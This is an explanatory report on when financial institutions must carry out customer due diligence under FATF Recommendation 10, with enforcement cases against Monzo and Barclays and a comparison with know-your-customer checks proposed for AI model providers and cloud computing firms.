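6. If it does reasonably believe this, it may choose not to ask. It files the report with whatever information it has.

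The paragraphs do not mention the quiet search in step 3, but it often makes the other steps easier. If a customer under suspicion has held an account for years, the bank probably has his name, address and date of birth and can report him without asking him anything. When the person is applying for an account, the bank can ask for her passport because it asks every applicant for one.

The man with the envelopes is much harder to deal with. If the bureau decides not to ask him for identification, its report may contain only a description, the amount, the time and perhaps some camera footage. The permission to skip the check therefore does the most harm with occasional customers, whom the institution knows least about. The bureau could reduce this problem by asking for identification more often in ordinary cases, such as all exchanges above EUR 1,000, but that would inconvenience many honest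 customers. AI providers that ask for identification after flagging an account have a similar difficulty, because the request itself may alert the user.

Under paragraph 3, an institution can skip the check only if it reasonably believes that the check *will* tip off the customer, so a vague worry that it might is probably not enough. The FATF uses "may" for skipping the check and "should" for filing the report. An institution can therefore carry out the check despite the risk, as long as it takes the risk into account, but if it skips the check, it must file the report.

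The bureau must also decide what to do with the man's money. Recommendation 10 ordinarily forbids a transaction if the institution cannot complete CDD, but a refusal could alert him as easily as a request for his passport. Paragraph 3 does not settle this. The 1991 directive generally required an institution to hold off on a suspicious transaction until it had informed the authorities, who could then tell it not to go ahead. If holding off was impossible, or was likely to frustrate efforts to pursue the people who would benefit, the institution could carry out the transaction and inform the authorities immediately afterwards. Under a rule like that, the bureau might change the EUR 2,000, let the man leave and send its report within minutes.

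### Doubt about the truth or adequacy of identity data

The remaining trigger applies when an institution doubts the "veracity or adequacy" of identity data it obtained earlier. The institution may doubt that the data are true, or that they are sufficient even if true.

As an example of doubt about veracity, suppose a bank opened an account for a customer who showed a passport and gave an address and phone number. Two years later, the bank's letters start to come back, the phone line is dead, and the police circulate a list of stolen passports that includes the customer's passport number. The bank now has good reason to think the customer gave a false identity.

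As an example of inadequate data, suppose a bank opened an account for a small import company and correctly recorded its registration number, its address and the names of two directors, but never found out who owns the company. The bank notices this when it reviews old files. It has no reason to think that anybody lied, but it cannot identify the beneficial owner from the data it has.

Some cases partly fit both words. If the owner of the import company sells it, the name on file was correct when the bank collected it but is now wrong. The triggers cover the case either way, so the bank does not have to decide which word fits.

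The Commonwealth chapter quotes Basel Committee guidance that a disconnected phone, returned mail or an incorrect email address deserves further investigation. For companies, it advises banks to ask about changes in structure or ownership, and to make sure they have verified at least two of the current signatories whenever the signatories change. It also recommends asking periodically about directors and shareholders, because a company can change hands while the same employees continue to sign for it.

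Neither the 1991 directive nor the 1996 FATF text had this trigger. In 2001, the Basel Committee advised banks that if they realized they lacked sufficient information about an existing customer, they should obtain it as quickly as possible. In 2003, the FATF turned this kind of advice to banks into a trigger on its own list.

Doubt about a customer's identity data does not by itself require a report. A bank whose letters come back can call the customer, explain the problem and ask for proof of the new address. Most such customers will have moved. If the bank also suspects laundering, it must report the suspicion and consider, before calling, whether the call would tip off the customer.

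The trigger also depends on the institution noticing a problem. A bank that never reviews its files or reads its returned mail will rarely have reason to doubt its customer data. Recommendation 10 makes monitoring part of CDD partly because monitoring can show a bank that it knows less about a customer than it thought.

### When an institution can rely on earlier checks

An institution does not have to repeat CDD for every transaction. Paragraph 10 of the Interpretive Note lets it rely on the identification and verification it has already carried out until it has doubts about the information. Such doubts might arise, for example, from a suspicion of money laundering in relation to the customer, or from a material change in how the customer uses the account that does not fit the customer's business profile.

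A change in how an account is used can cast doubt on the bank's identity data for the customer. Suppose a florist's business account has received about EUR 8,000 a month in card payments for six years. One month it receives EUR 90,000 from three foreign companies and sends nearly all of it abroad the next day. The florist's passport is still genuine, but she may have sold the business or let somebody else use the account for a fee, in which case the bank's file describes a person who no longer controls it. The bank needs to find out who is using the account now and what for.

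A smaller change would not have this effect. If the florist's takings nearly double to EUR 15,000 in February, that is quite normal for a flower shop because of Valentine's Day. The same jump in August might be worth asking about. Paragraph 10 sets no percentage or amount for a "material" change, since what is normal depends so much on the customer.

Earlier checks can also become less reliable when an account has been inactive for a long time. The Commonwealth's guidance specifically says that banks should confirm the customer's details again when someone reactivates a dormant account. A person who gives the right account number after several years could be the original customer, a relative or a thief.

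### Customers who predate the rules

A check triggered by account opening misses customers who opened their accounts before the law required checks. By 2003 banks had many such customers, often with little more than a name and a signature on file. A bank with two million of them would need a million hours of staff time to check them all at half an hour each.

The FATF's Recommendation 5 applied in full to new customers, and institutions were to apply it to existing customers "on the basis of materiality and risk" and at appropriate times. For guidance, the FATF's 2003 notes referred to the Basel Committee's 2001 paper, which suggested reviewing a customer's records when a significant transaction took place, when the bank's documentation standards changed substantially, or when the way the account operated changed materially.

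Paragraph 13 of the current Interpretive Note keeps the rule and adds that institutions should consider whether and when they carried out CDD before, and how adequate the resulting data are. "Existing customers" here means customers an institution already had when the national requirements came into force.

Suppose a bank has two accounts from 1985. One is a retired teacher's savings account, with a balance of EUR 1,200 and one deposit a year. The other belongs to a trading company, and a lawyer opened it without naming the client. The bank should check the company first, because it doesn't know who owns the company and the company may move large sums. It could wait to update the teacher's file until she next visits a branch or asks for another product.

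This was probably the only workable approach, but the FATF sets no deadline, so a quiet old account can go without a proper check for a very long time. The doubt trigger partly solves this problem, since a bank that finds only a signature in an old file can hardly consider the data adequate, but the bank has to open the file first.

### From Recommendation 5 to Recommendation 10

The European Union included the same suspicion and doubt triggers in its 2005 directive. According to the Council of the European Union's text, the 1991 directive contained relatively little detail on how to identify customers, and the new international standards called for more.

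In February 2012 the FATF merged the nine Special Recommendations into the main forty and renumbered nearly everything. *Recommendation 10*, a page from the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, shows that the list of triggers changed little. The USD/EUR 15,000 threshold moved from the notes into the Recommendation itself, and the wire-transfer trigger now refers to Recommendation 16 instead of Special Recommendation VII.

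The numbers can mislead anyone who reads older documents:

| Subject | 1996 | 2003 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification of customers, later CDD | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Record-keeping | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Reporting of suspicions | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| Tipping-off | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| Wire transfers | None | Special Recommendation VII | 16 |

In a bank manual from 2008, Recommendation 10 refers to how long to keep records, and the rules on when to check a customer will be under Recommendation 5.

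## 2012 to 2026: changed thresholds, fewer repeat checks and failures in practice

Recommendation 10 still has the five triggers that the FATF listed in 2012. Changes since then have mostly been to the amounts and kinds of payment covered. People without an account now face checks on smaller sums, especially when they buy cryptocurrency. In the United States, companies that already have a bank account have faced fewer checks since February 2026.

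### Lower thresholds for virtual assets and in European law

When the FATF explained in 2019 how its standards apply to businesses that deal in virtual assets, it set their threshold for one-off transactions at USD/EUR 1,000 instead of the general USD/EUR 15,000. Someone with no account can therefore change EUR 5,000 in banknotes at an exchange bureau without showing a passport, but must show identification to buy EUR 5,000 of bitcoin at an exchange that follows the standard. Bitcoin can cross a border in minutes, and everyone else may see the recipient only as a string of characters, so the exchange is often the only business that can find out a name.

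The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) lowers several thresholds. It cuts the general threshold, in place since 1991, from 15,000 to EUR 10,000. All but a few provisions apply from 10 July 2027, according to eucrim's *The EU's New AML Single Rulebook Regulation*. Unlike the earlier directives, the regulation binds banks directly, without first being written into each country's law.

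| One-off transaction | FATF (USD/EUR) | EU from July 2027 (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| General | Above 15,000 | 10,000 or more |
| Payment for someone with no account | Above 1,000 | 1,000 or more |
| Virtual assets | Above 1,000 | 1,000 or more, with an identity check below that |
| Cash | No separate amount | Identity check at 3,000 or more |
| Gambling | 3,000 or more, casinos only | 2,000 or more |

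An "identity check" in the table means that the business identifies the customer and verifies the identity, but does not have to complete the rest of CDD. Every virtual asset transaction now requires an identity check, even a EUR 40 purchase of bitcoin. At the EUR 1,000 threshold, the exchange must also ask about such things as the purpose of the transaction. The cash rule does not apply in countries that already limit large cash payments to EUR 3,000 or less.

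The regulation also adds two triggers that are not in Recommendation 10. One applies when a business helps to create a company, whatever the value of the transaction. The other applies when a business doubts whether the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone the customer has authorised. Suppose a bank has a correct and complete file on an 80-year-old account holder, and a caller who knows her passwords sounds like a man of about 25. The European text requires the bank to carry out CDD, but the FATF's doubt trigger does not clearly apply, because the data on file are correct.

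The FATF does not specify when transactions stop being linked. The regulation gave the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority until 10 July 2026 to draft criteria for this. The authority also had to propose which sectors or transactions are risky enough to need a general threshold below EUR 10,000. The European Commission can then turn these drafts into binding rules, so the amounts in the table may fall further for some businesses.

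### From wire transfers to "payments or value transfers"

The June 2025 revision of Recommendation 16 covers "payments or value transfers" instead of only wire transfers, and the trigger in Recommendation 10 now uses the same words. CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people, writes in *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule* that the FATF wanted a rule that does not depend on the technology, because payment methods had changed so much since 2012. FATF (2025) similarly attributed the change to fintech companies and digital payment systems now doing work that only a few traditional banks used to do.

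The main differences for a cross-border payment between two people are as follows.

| | 2012 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's details above USD/EUR 1,000 | Name, account number, and one of: address, identity number, customer number, or date and place of birth | Name, account number, address and date of birth |
| Recipient's details above USD/EUR 1,000 | Name and account number | Name, account number, country and town |
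| Details at or below the threshold | Both names and account numbers | The same |
| What the recipient's institution looks for | Missing information | Missing information and misdirected payments |

As before, a reference number replaces the account number if there is no account, and institutions have to verify the information for transfers above a threshold of at most USD/EUR 1,000.

Suppose a man with no account goes to a corner shop that acts as an agent for a mobile money company and asks to send cash to a friend abroad. In a country that uses the EUR 1,000 threshold, if he sends EUR 900, the company normally has to record his name and his friend's but not verify them. If he sends EUR 1,100, it has to verify his name, address and date of birth before sending the money.

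For the sender, the revision changes what the company has to collect more than when it has to check him. The company could previously send his identity number instead of his address, but now it cannot. The revision could exclude people with no fixed address or no record of their birth. Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes, however, that the year of birth is enough if the full date is not available, and that the FATF plans further guidance for people with no recorded date of birth. The new text also states that the FATF does not intend the rule to harm financial inclusion, but a cautious payment company could still turn such customers away.

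The new duty to look for misdirected payments addresses fraud more than money laundering. A fraudster might persuade a pensioner to send EUR 4,000 to "her bank's safe account", when the account number belongs to a stranger. Under the old rule, the payment could go through as long as no field was empty. Under the revised rule, the recipient's institution must do at least one of three things: compare the name with the account number, monitor its accounts in a way that would detect such payments, or match the details against a check made before the payment was sent. Only the first would reliably stop the pensioner's money before it arrived, but institutions may choose one of the others instead.

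Card purchases remain largely exempt, but the FATF now counts a payment as a purchase only if a financial institution has signed up the seller to accept cards. For withdrawals from foreign cash machines, the card number must accompany the transaction. If the bank that runs the machine asks for the cardholder's name, the card issuer must supply it within three business days. The requirements for domestic payments have not changed.

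All this takes effect at the end of 2030. CGAP calls the delay a notable departure from the FATF's usual practice of applying changes immediately. The FATF still publishes the old version of Recommendation 16 next to the current standards. In October 2025 it published the method its assessors will use to grade countries on the new rule, but the guidance on how to follow the rule is taking longer. In a consultation from 24 June to 21 August 2026, FATF (2026) asked, among other things, whether its draft guidance was clear enough about how the rule applies to digital wallets and mobile money, the newer methods that the change of wording was supposed to cover.

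Even 2030 may be too early for some countries. The FATF set its ceiling of USD/EUR 1,000 in 2005, but the US version of the rule still starts at $3,000, as Mayer Brown points out.

### The American relief from repeat checks

In 2016 FinCEN issued a rule that, from May 2018, required banks and certain other institutions to identify the beneficial owners of companies that opened accounts. Under the rule, a company's beneficial owners are anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The institution had to identify them every time the company opened an account, even if the company had opened another a week earlier and nothing about it had changed.

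Recommendation 10 does not require this repetition, because its trigger is a new relationship, not a new account. The repetition was partly a side effect of FinCEN's wording. Banks had strongly opposed having to investigate the owners of all their existing corporate customers, so FinCEN limited the rule to "new accounts", meaning every account a company opened after the start date. Existing customers were therefore not asked about their owners until they opened another account, but new customers were asked each time they opened one. FinCEN argued that opening an account was "a relatively convenient and otherwise appropriate occasion" to get up-to-date information about owners.

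It dropped this requirement on 13 February 2026. Under FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an institution has to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners only:

1. when the company first opens an account with that institution;
2. whenever the institution later knows of facts that would reasonably call into question the reliability of the ownership information it holds;
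3. when the institution's own risk-based procedures for ongoing CDD call for it.

In the third case, the bank can reuse the information it already has if the customer confirms that it is still correct. A spoken confirmation is enough, but the bank must keep a record of it. If the customer cannot confirm the information, or the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it, the bank must identify and verify the owners again.

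The first two events are close to the FATF's triggers for new relationships and for doubtful data. The American list does not include suspicion as a separate event. A bank that suspects a corporate customer of money laundering must still report the suspicion, but whether it must also recheck who owns the company depends on what caused the suspicion and on the bank's own written procedures.

The order covers only beneficial owners. Banks still have to identify the company, monitor its transactions and update its information according to risk. They may also keep checking owners at every new account. Financial Services Perspectives' *FinCEN's New Exceptive Relief Order* (2026), a commentary for the industry, warned institutions not to treat the order as a reason to scale back their other anti-money-laundering work.

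Trade associations had campaigned for the change for years. In 2020 the Bank Policy Institute said the requirement was extremely burdensome for banks that routinely open several accounts for a customer on the same day, and had no corresponding benefit. Two other associations made similar complaints in 2022, and one of them asked FinCEN to apply the rule to each customer instead of each account. For example, a property developer that keeps a separate account for each building might open twelve accounts in one morning, all with the same owners.

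FinCEN had already reduced this burden, though. From April 2018, a bank could rely on the ownership information it had collected for an earlier account if the customer confirmed that it was still accurate and the bank knew of no reason to doubt it. The developer's bank therefore had to record twelve confirmations instead of investigating ownership twelve times. Later in 2018, FinCEN also exempted some routine renewals, such as those of safe deposit boxes and of loans that needed no new credit approval.

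The best argument for keeping repeat checks is that a bank can only act on what it knows. Suppose a machinery dealer has had an account since 2019. In 2024 its owner sells 60 per cent of the business to a foreign buyer, but the same two employees still sign for it. In 2026 the dealer opens two more accounts. Under the old rule, the bank would have asked whether its ownership information was still right, and the dealer would have had to disclose the sale or lie on record. Under the new rule, the bank may not ask until its next periodic review, and it probably won't learn of the sale from a public register.

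FinCEN accepts that the repeat checks "may generate useful information", but it dropped them mainly because they no longer fitted its risk-based approach or the administration's policy of reducing regulation. The order does not estimate how much money banks will save or how many changes of ownership they will miss, so there is little basis for judging whether the savings justify the missed changes.

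The industry's examples are mostly of accounts that a company opens on the same day or close together, but the danger is in accounts opened years apart. FinCEN could have required a fresh confirmation only when the last one was more than, say, a year old. This would have removed most of the pointless repetition and still caught the machinery dealer. Instead, each bank now decides how often to ask. FinCEN expects to make further changes to the 2016 rule and can revoke the relief at any time.

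### An experiment with company-formation agents

Businesses that skip customer checks are unlikely to keep good records of it, so Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation agents in 182 countries, asking for help in setting up a company that could not be traced to its owner. The FATF standards require agents who form companies to carry out CDD on the client, so each request should have led to a demand for proof of identity.

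The researchers randomly chose which email each agent got. Some emails seemed to come from low-risk customers, and others from people who looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the choice was random, differences in the replies are likely due to differences in the emails.

In 48 per cent of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the standard more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, but offering them extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Many agents also failed to react to quite obvious signs of risk.

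The evidence comes from email exchanges, not completed incorporations, so some agents who asked for no identification at first might have required a passport before filing any papers. Many American agents also had no legal duty to ask at the time, so their replies are better evidence of the gap between the FATF standards and American law than of disobedience. But these limits don't easily explain the result for tax havens. Those jurisdictions had been under heavy international pressure for years, which suggests that agents act on a trigger when somebody is checking whether they do.

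### Monzo's checks on new and existing customers

Enforcement cases against banks provide more detail, because regulators can read the banks' files. They do not show how common failures are, since regulators pick cases in which something has gone wrong. In July 2025, the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Monzo, an app-based bank, £21.1 million. The FCA counted this as its tenth fine in four years for a bank's failings in financial crime controls.

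Monzo grew from about 250,000 customers in early 2017 to over 12 million by April 2025. Its failings began at account opening, the most basic trigger for customer checks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo checked new customers between October 2018 and August 2020 but left out much of what the law required. It compared a selfie video with a photograph of an identity document but did not ask what the customer wanted the account for. Its procedures for business customers did not provide for verifying all the beneficial owners, and it later had to verify about 19,198 owners and controllers.

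In early 2019 Monzo also stopped requiring new personal customers to pass an address check. The guidance at the time allowed this, but Monzo's policy was to accept only UK residents, and without the check it could not tell where customers lived. Some gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The bank also advertised that it did not verify addresses, which may have attracted people who did not want to give their real one.

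Monzo had dropped the check because it thought that failing it was not a reliable sign of criminality. About 20 per cent of its existing current account customers had failed. Among those it considered higher-risk, though, the figure was 47 per cent, so a customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group:

47 ÷ 20 = 2.35

A failed address check was a useful signal, and Monzo could have used it to decide whom to ask for more information instead of discarding it. The failure did not prove that a customer was higher-risk. If, for example, 2 per cent of all customers were higher-risk, only about 5 per cent of those who failed the check would be.

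Monzo expected its transaction monitoring to make up for thin checks at signup. An internal review had concluded that customers' behaviour was a better indicator of crime than those checks. There is some sense in this, but monitoring compares what customers do with what the bank expects them to do, and Monzo had not asked customers how they intended to use their accounts. A payment of £30,000 from abroad may be normal for an importer but very strange for a student. In 2019 the officer responsible for Monzo's anti-money-laundering controls reported that, without information on intended use, it was difficult to tell whether later activity was out of character.

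Monzo had no working trigger for repeat checks either. Its policy called for them according to risk, but it had not defined the circumstances in which it would carry out CDD on a customer again, and it did not review existing customers' records to make sure they were up to date.

Monzo also failed to notice when the same person signed up twice. An outside expert that the FCA required Monzo to appoint found 4,213 active customers who had signed up more than once, 36 of them more than four times. Two customers whose accounts Monzo had closed over financial crime concerns had active accounts again, rated "No Risk Identified". If account-opening checks do not recognise returning customers, people the bank has removed can open new accounts. Two months before the expert reported this, Monzo had told the FCA that it had controls to catch duplicates.

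From August 2020, a formal requirement barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Because the bank had no clear definition of high risk, the requirement listed 19 characteristics and activities to look for, so every application now called for a specific set of checks. By June 2022 Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the requirement, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. It had also failed to apply some of the controls, or had applied them to incorrect information, in cases connected to another 167,444 accounts. Monzo has since overhauled its controls, and the FCA lifted the last of the restrictions in February 2025.

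### Two missed triggers at Barclays

A week after the Monzo fine, the FCA fined two Barclays companies a total of £42 million over two customers. One case involved a failure at account opening. WealthTek, an investment firm, wanted an account to hold its clients' money. Barclays opened the account without checking the public register of financial firms, which, as the FCA pointed out, would have shown that WealthTek was not permitted to hold client money. Clients then paid in £34 million, and some later could not get all of their money back.

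This check would have taken a few minutes and required nothing from the customer. As part of the third CDD measure, Barclays needed to establish whether WealthTek could lawfully use the account for its stated purpose. A passport from WealthTek's principal partner would not have revealed the problem, because the firm's identity was not in question. Barclays paid a £3.1 million fine and agreed to pay £6.3 million to WealthTek clients who had lost money.

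The larger fine, £39.3 million, was for Barclays' dealings with Stunt & Co, which became a customer in January 2015. According to FCA (2025), Barclays rated the company low-risk without finding out enough about its business or where its money came from. Stunt & Co then received £46.8 million in just over a year from Fowler Oldfield, which turned out to be a large money laundering operation.

Barclays could have caught the mistake later, when it received two clear warnings. The authorities gave it information about suspected money laundering through Fowler Oldfield, and it learned that the police had raided both firms. In Recommendation 10's terms, the first warning should at least have made Barclays consider whether there were grounds for suspicion, and both gave it good reason to doubt whether its information on a supposedly low-risk customer was adequate. Barclays did not properly reconsider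 the risk after either warning. It reviewed its exposure to Fowler Oldfield only after learning that the FCA had decided to prosecute NatWest over that bank's relationship with the firm.

Two Fowler Oldfield directors were convicted of money laundering in March 2025. James Stunt, who owned Stunt & Co, was acquitted of laundering charges over the money his company received. His acquittal does not excuse Barclays, because a bank has to act on suspicion or doubt long before a trial ends. If Barclays had asked where the money came from and got a satisfactory answer, it would have had a reason to keep the customer.

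## 2020 to 2025: from open AI signup to ID for stronger models

No regulator could fine AI providers for missing a customer check. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began giving outside developers access to its models in 2020, it asked what they wanted to build but very little about who they were. By April 2025, it required some developers to show a passport or driving licence before using its newest models. In the years between, researchers and the US government proposed customer checks modelled on those in banking, but aimed them at companies that rent out computing power.

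### Applications and launch reviews for GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, which gave access to GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user types in. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API would start as a free two-month private beta, a trial limited to people the company had let in. Developers still had to wait for an invitation for 15 months after those two months.

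A developer faced a review at two points, first when requesting access. Flowrite, a start-up that makes email-writing software, got access after five days. According to its *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days*, the application form was fairly simple and asked about little except the intended use.

The second review came when a developer wanted to launch a finished application. OpenAI considered whether the application was a kind of use it supported, how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. A shop that wanted GPT-3 to sort complaints into six categories would have had little trouble getting approval, because the software could only produce one of six labels. A tool that wrote articles of any length on any subject was harder to approve, since a spammer or propagandist could also use it. OpenAI suggested ways to make such tools safer,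 such as limiting the length of the text or having a person review it first.

In banking terms, OpenAI asked about the purpose of the relationship but mostly skipped identity checks. Monzo was doing roughly the reverse at the time. OpenAI's approach could stop an honest developer from launching a dangerous product, but it was much weaker against a dishonest one, who could describe a harmless product instead. A spammer who wanted the generated text for his own use had no product to launch, so OpenAI would have had to catch him through monitoring.

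By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Most of those developers had therefore not launched anything yet. OpenAI required developers to adopt safety measures before launch, such as rate limits, user verification or human review of outputs. A developer might therefore have had to check its own users more carefully than OpenAI had checked the developer.

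On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list. Anyone in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting immediately, though OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, which included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took this as a sign that OpenAI thought GPT-3 was safe enough and that it could monitor the model's use well enough.

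Monzo had taken a similar risk by relying on monitoring. The risk was more reasonable for OpenAI, because it could inspect the text that customers sent and received. GPT-3 was also a weak model by later standards, which limited the harm an abuser could do if the monitoring missed them.

### Microsoft's restricted services and the wider release of GPT-4

Microsoft instead reviewed existing customers when they wanted a more sensitive service, an early version of a check on an access upgrade. When it began to offer GPT-3 through Azure, its cloud service, it admitted only selected Azure customers, and The Batch's *GPT-3 for All* reported that the service would include monitoring for abuse. Microsoft has used registration forms similarly for other sensitive Azure services, such as facial recognition. A customer can open an Azure account and rent ordinary servers without such a form, but has to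 register and state a purpose before using a restricted service.

OpenAI released its next big upgrade, GPT-4, in March 2023 with a new waiting list, and millions of developers asked for access. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that all paying API customers could use the model. A payment record is a poor substitute for an identity check, because it shows only that somebody with a working card has paid the bills. But it requires no extra effort from the customer, and it makes opening dozens of throwaway accounts more expensive.

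### Egan and Heim's checks on computing power

The first detailed proposals to copy banks' customer checks concerned an earlier stage of the AI business, the training of models. Training adjusts a model by running huge amounts of data through it, which takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few developers own that many, so most rent them from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

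They proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers whose total number of calculations passed a threshold. They suggested setting it at about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold at the time, and a company that could spend an estimated $50 million on training could easily afford the cost of complying.

Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so they can work out the total without looking at a customer's data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and that a customer rents 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the customer reaches the threshold after:

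10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

Egan and Heim suggested warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Here they would come after about 14 and 23 days, leaving the cloud company six days from the second warning to finish the checks. If the customer still hadn't passed on day 29, the company would have to cut off access.

The arrangement resembles the simplified measure in paragraph 21 of the Interpretive Note, which lets banks delay verifying low-risk customers until their transactions pass a set amount. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to review their threshold regularly. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build an equally capable model, so dangerous models would gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

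Egan and Heim expected customers to try splitting their computing orders to avoid checks, as bank customers do with cash transactions. A developer might break a project into smaller pieces, or rent a third of the chips from each of three cloud companies. This is harder than splitting cash, because training works best on a large group of chips with very fast connections between them. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, so the cloud company normally knows about them in advance.

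To catch developers who split their work among providers, cloud companies would have to compare customers, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection as one technical aid. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists.

The checks would resemble those a bank makes. The cloud company would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, verify the details against government registers, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. This monitoring is difficult because training a new model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing, and cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers are doing. Egan and Heim thought the number of chips and how the customer wanted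 them connected might provide enough evidence.

They also drew a lesson about enforcement from American banks, which largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. For the longer term, they suggested an international body for computing controls, similar to the FATF.

Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered everyone who might misuse AI. They accepted that it would miss some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons but need far less computing than GPT-4. They also left out the computing used to run finished models, so someone who opened an ordinary API account and asked GPT-4 for help with a crime would never have come near the threshold.

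### The 2024 proposal from the Department of Commerce

The US government was already working on a broader rule for cloud companies. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose a rule requiring these companies to check the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report the training of certain models. On 29 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal to carry out both orders.

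The problem it described was mainly hackers renting American servers. When somebody traces an attack to one server, the hacker abandons it and quickly rents another, perhaps through a foreign reseller that keeps no record of its customers' identities. Closing an account achieves little if the same person can soon open another under a different name.

The full text, which is available in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, relies on several definitions:

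- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS)** means processing power, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their own choice. Free trials count.
- **An account** is a formal business relationship for providing IaaS, with a record of the transactions.
- **A foreign customer** is anyone who is not a US person. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anybody located in the United States.
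- **A beneficial owner** is someone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of a customer, or who has substantial control over it.
- **A large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use** is one that meets technical conditions set by the department and could help with such things as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people or overloading websites.

Two events would have created duties, and the first was the opening of an account. Suppose a software company in Brazil wanted to rent servers from an American cloud company. Before opening the account, the cloud company would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, along with the names of its beneficial owners. It would also have had to verify the identities of the customer and the owners, through documents or other means. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps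 To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that the proposal left out national identity numbers because verifying them would be too burdensome and wasn't necessary.

Cloud companies could have decided how to verify customers and what a customer could do before being verified. They would also have needed procedures requiring customers to report new owners. If the Brazilian company sold a 30 per cent stake a year later, the buyer would have had to go through the same identification. A change of ownership would therefore have triggered a new check, provided that the customer reported it.

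The proposal exempted American customers from verification, but a cloud company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The obvious way to evade the rule was to pose as an American. The proposal called for reasonable due diligence on anyone who claimed to be American, so a careful company might have ended up checking most of its American customers too.

The second event was a transaction that did or could result in a foreign person training one of these large models. The cloud company would have had to report it to the department within 15 days, giving the customer's identity, the expected dates and amount of computing, and the measures for protecting the finished model from theft. The transaction would not have required a second identity check, since the company should have identified the customer when the account opened. Like American banks' cash reports, the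 report would not have implied that the customer had done anything wrong.

A transaction could also become reportable after it was agreed. In one of the department's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the planned model does not meet the technical conditions. After training starts, adjustments or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them, and the company must then report the transaction. A check at account opening or on the original contract would have missed this case.

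The proposal would probably not have covered most ordinary AI accounts, because a customer who sends questions to a provider's model is not running software of their own choice on rented servers. It would have covered someone who rented a server to run a downloaded model.

### Objections and the proposal's status in late 2026

When the Commerce Department first asked for views in 2021, it received 21 comments. Many supported some form of record-keeping, but some argued that hackers could get past any identity check. Others worried about the cost, or expected foreign customers to move to cloud companies in other countries. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal but called the proposed measures ineffective. It also warned that they would create new privacy risks for customers and make American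 cloud companies less competitive.

The point about clever hackers holds for the most capable ones, who can buy stolen identities. But a hacker who replaces servers every few days would need a steady supply of identities, and each one costs money and leaves traces. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because cloud companies would have had to collect data from every customer to identify the foreign ones.

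Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department has apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal since. AGORA lists it as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows the department as still processing the consultation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rest on an order Trump had signed four years earlier.

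BIS has since dealt with Chinese companies' use of rented chips in a separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls since 2009. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

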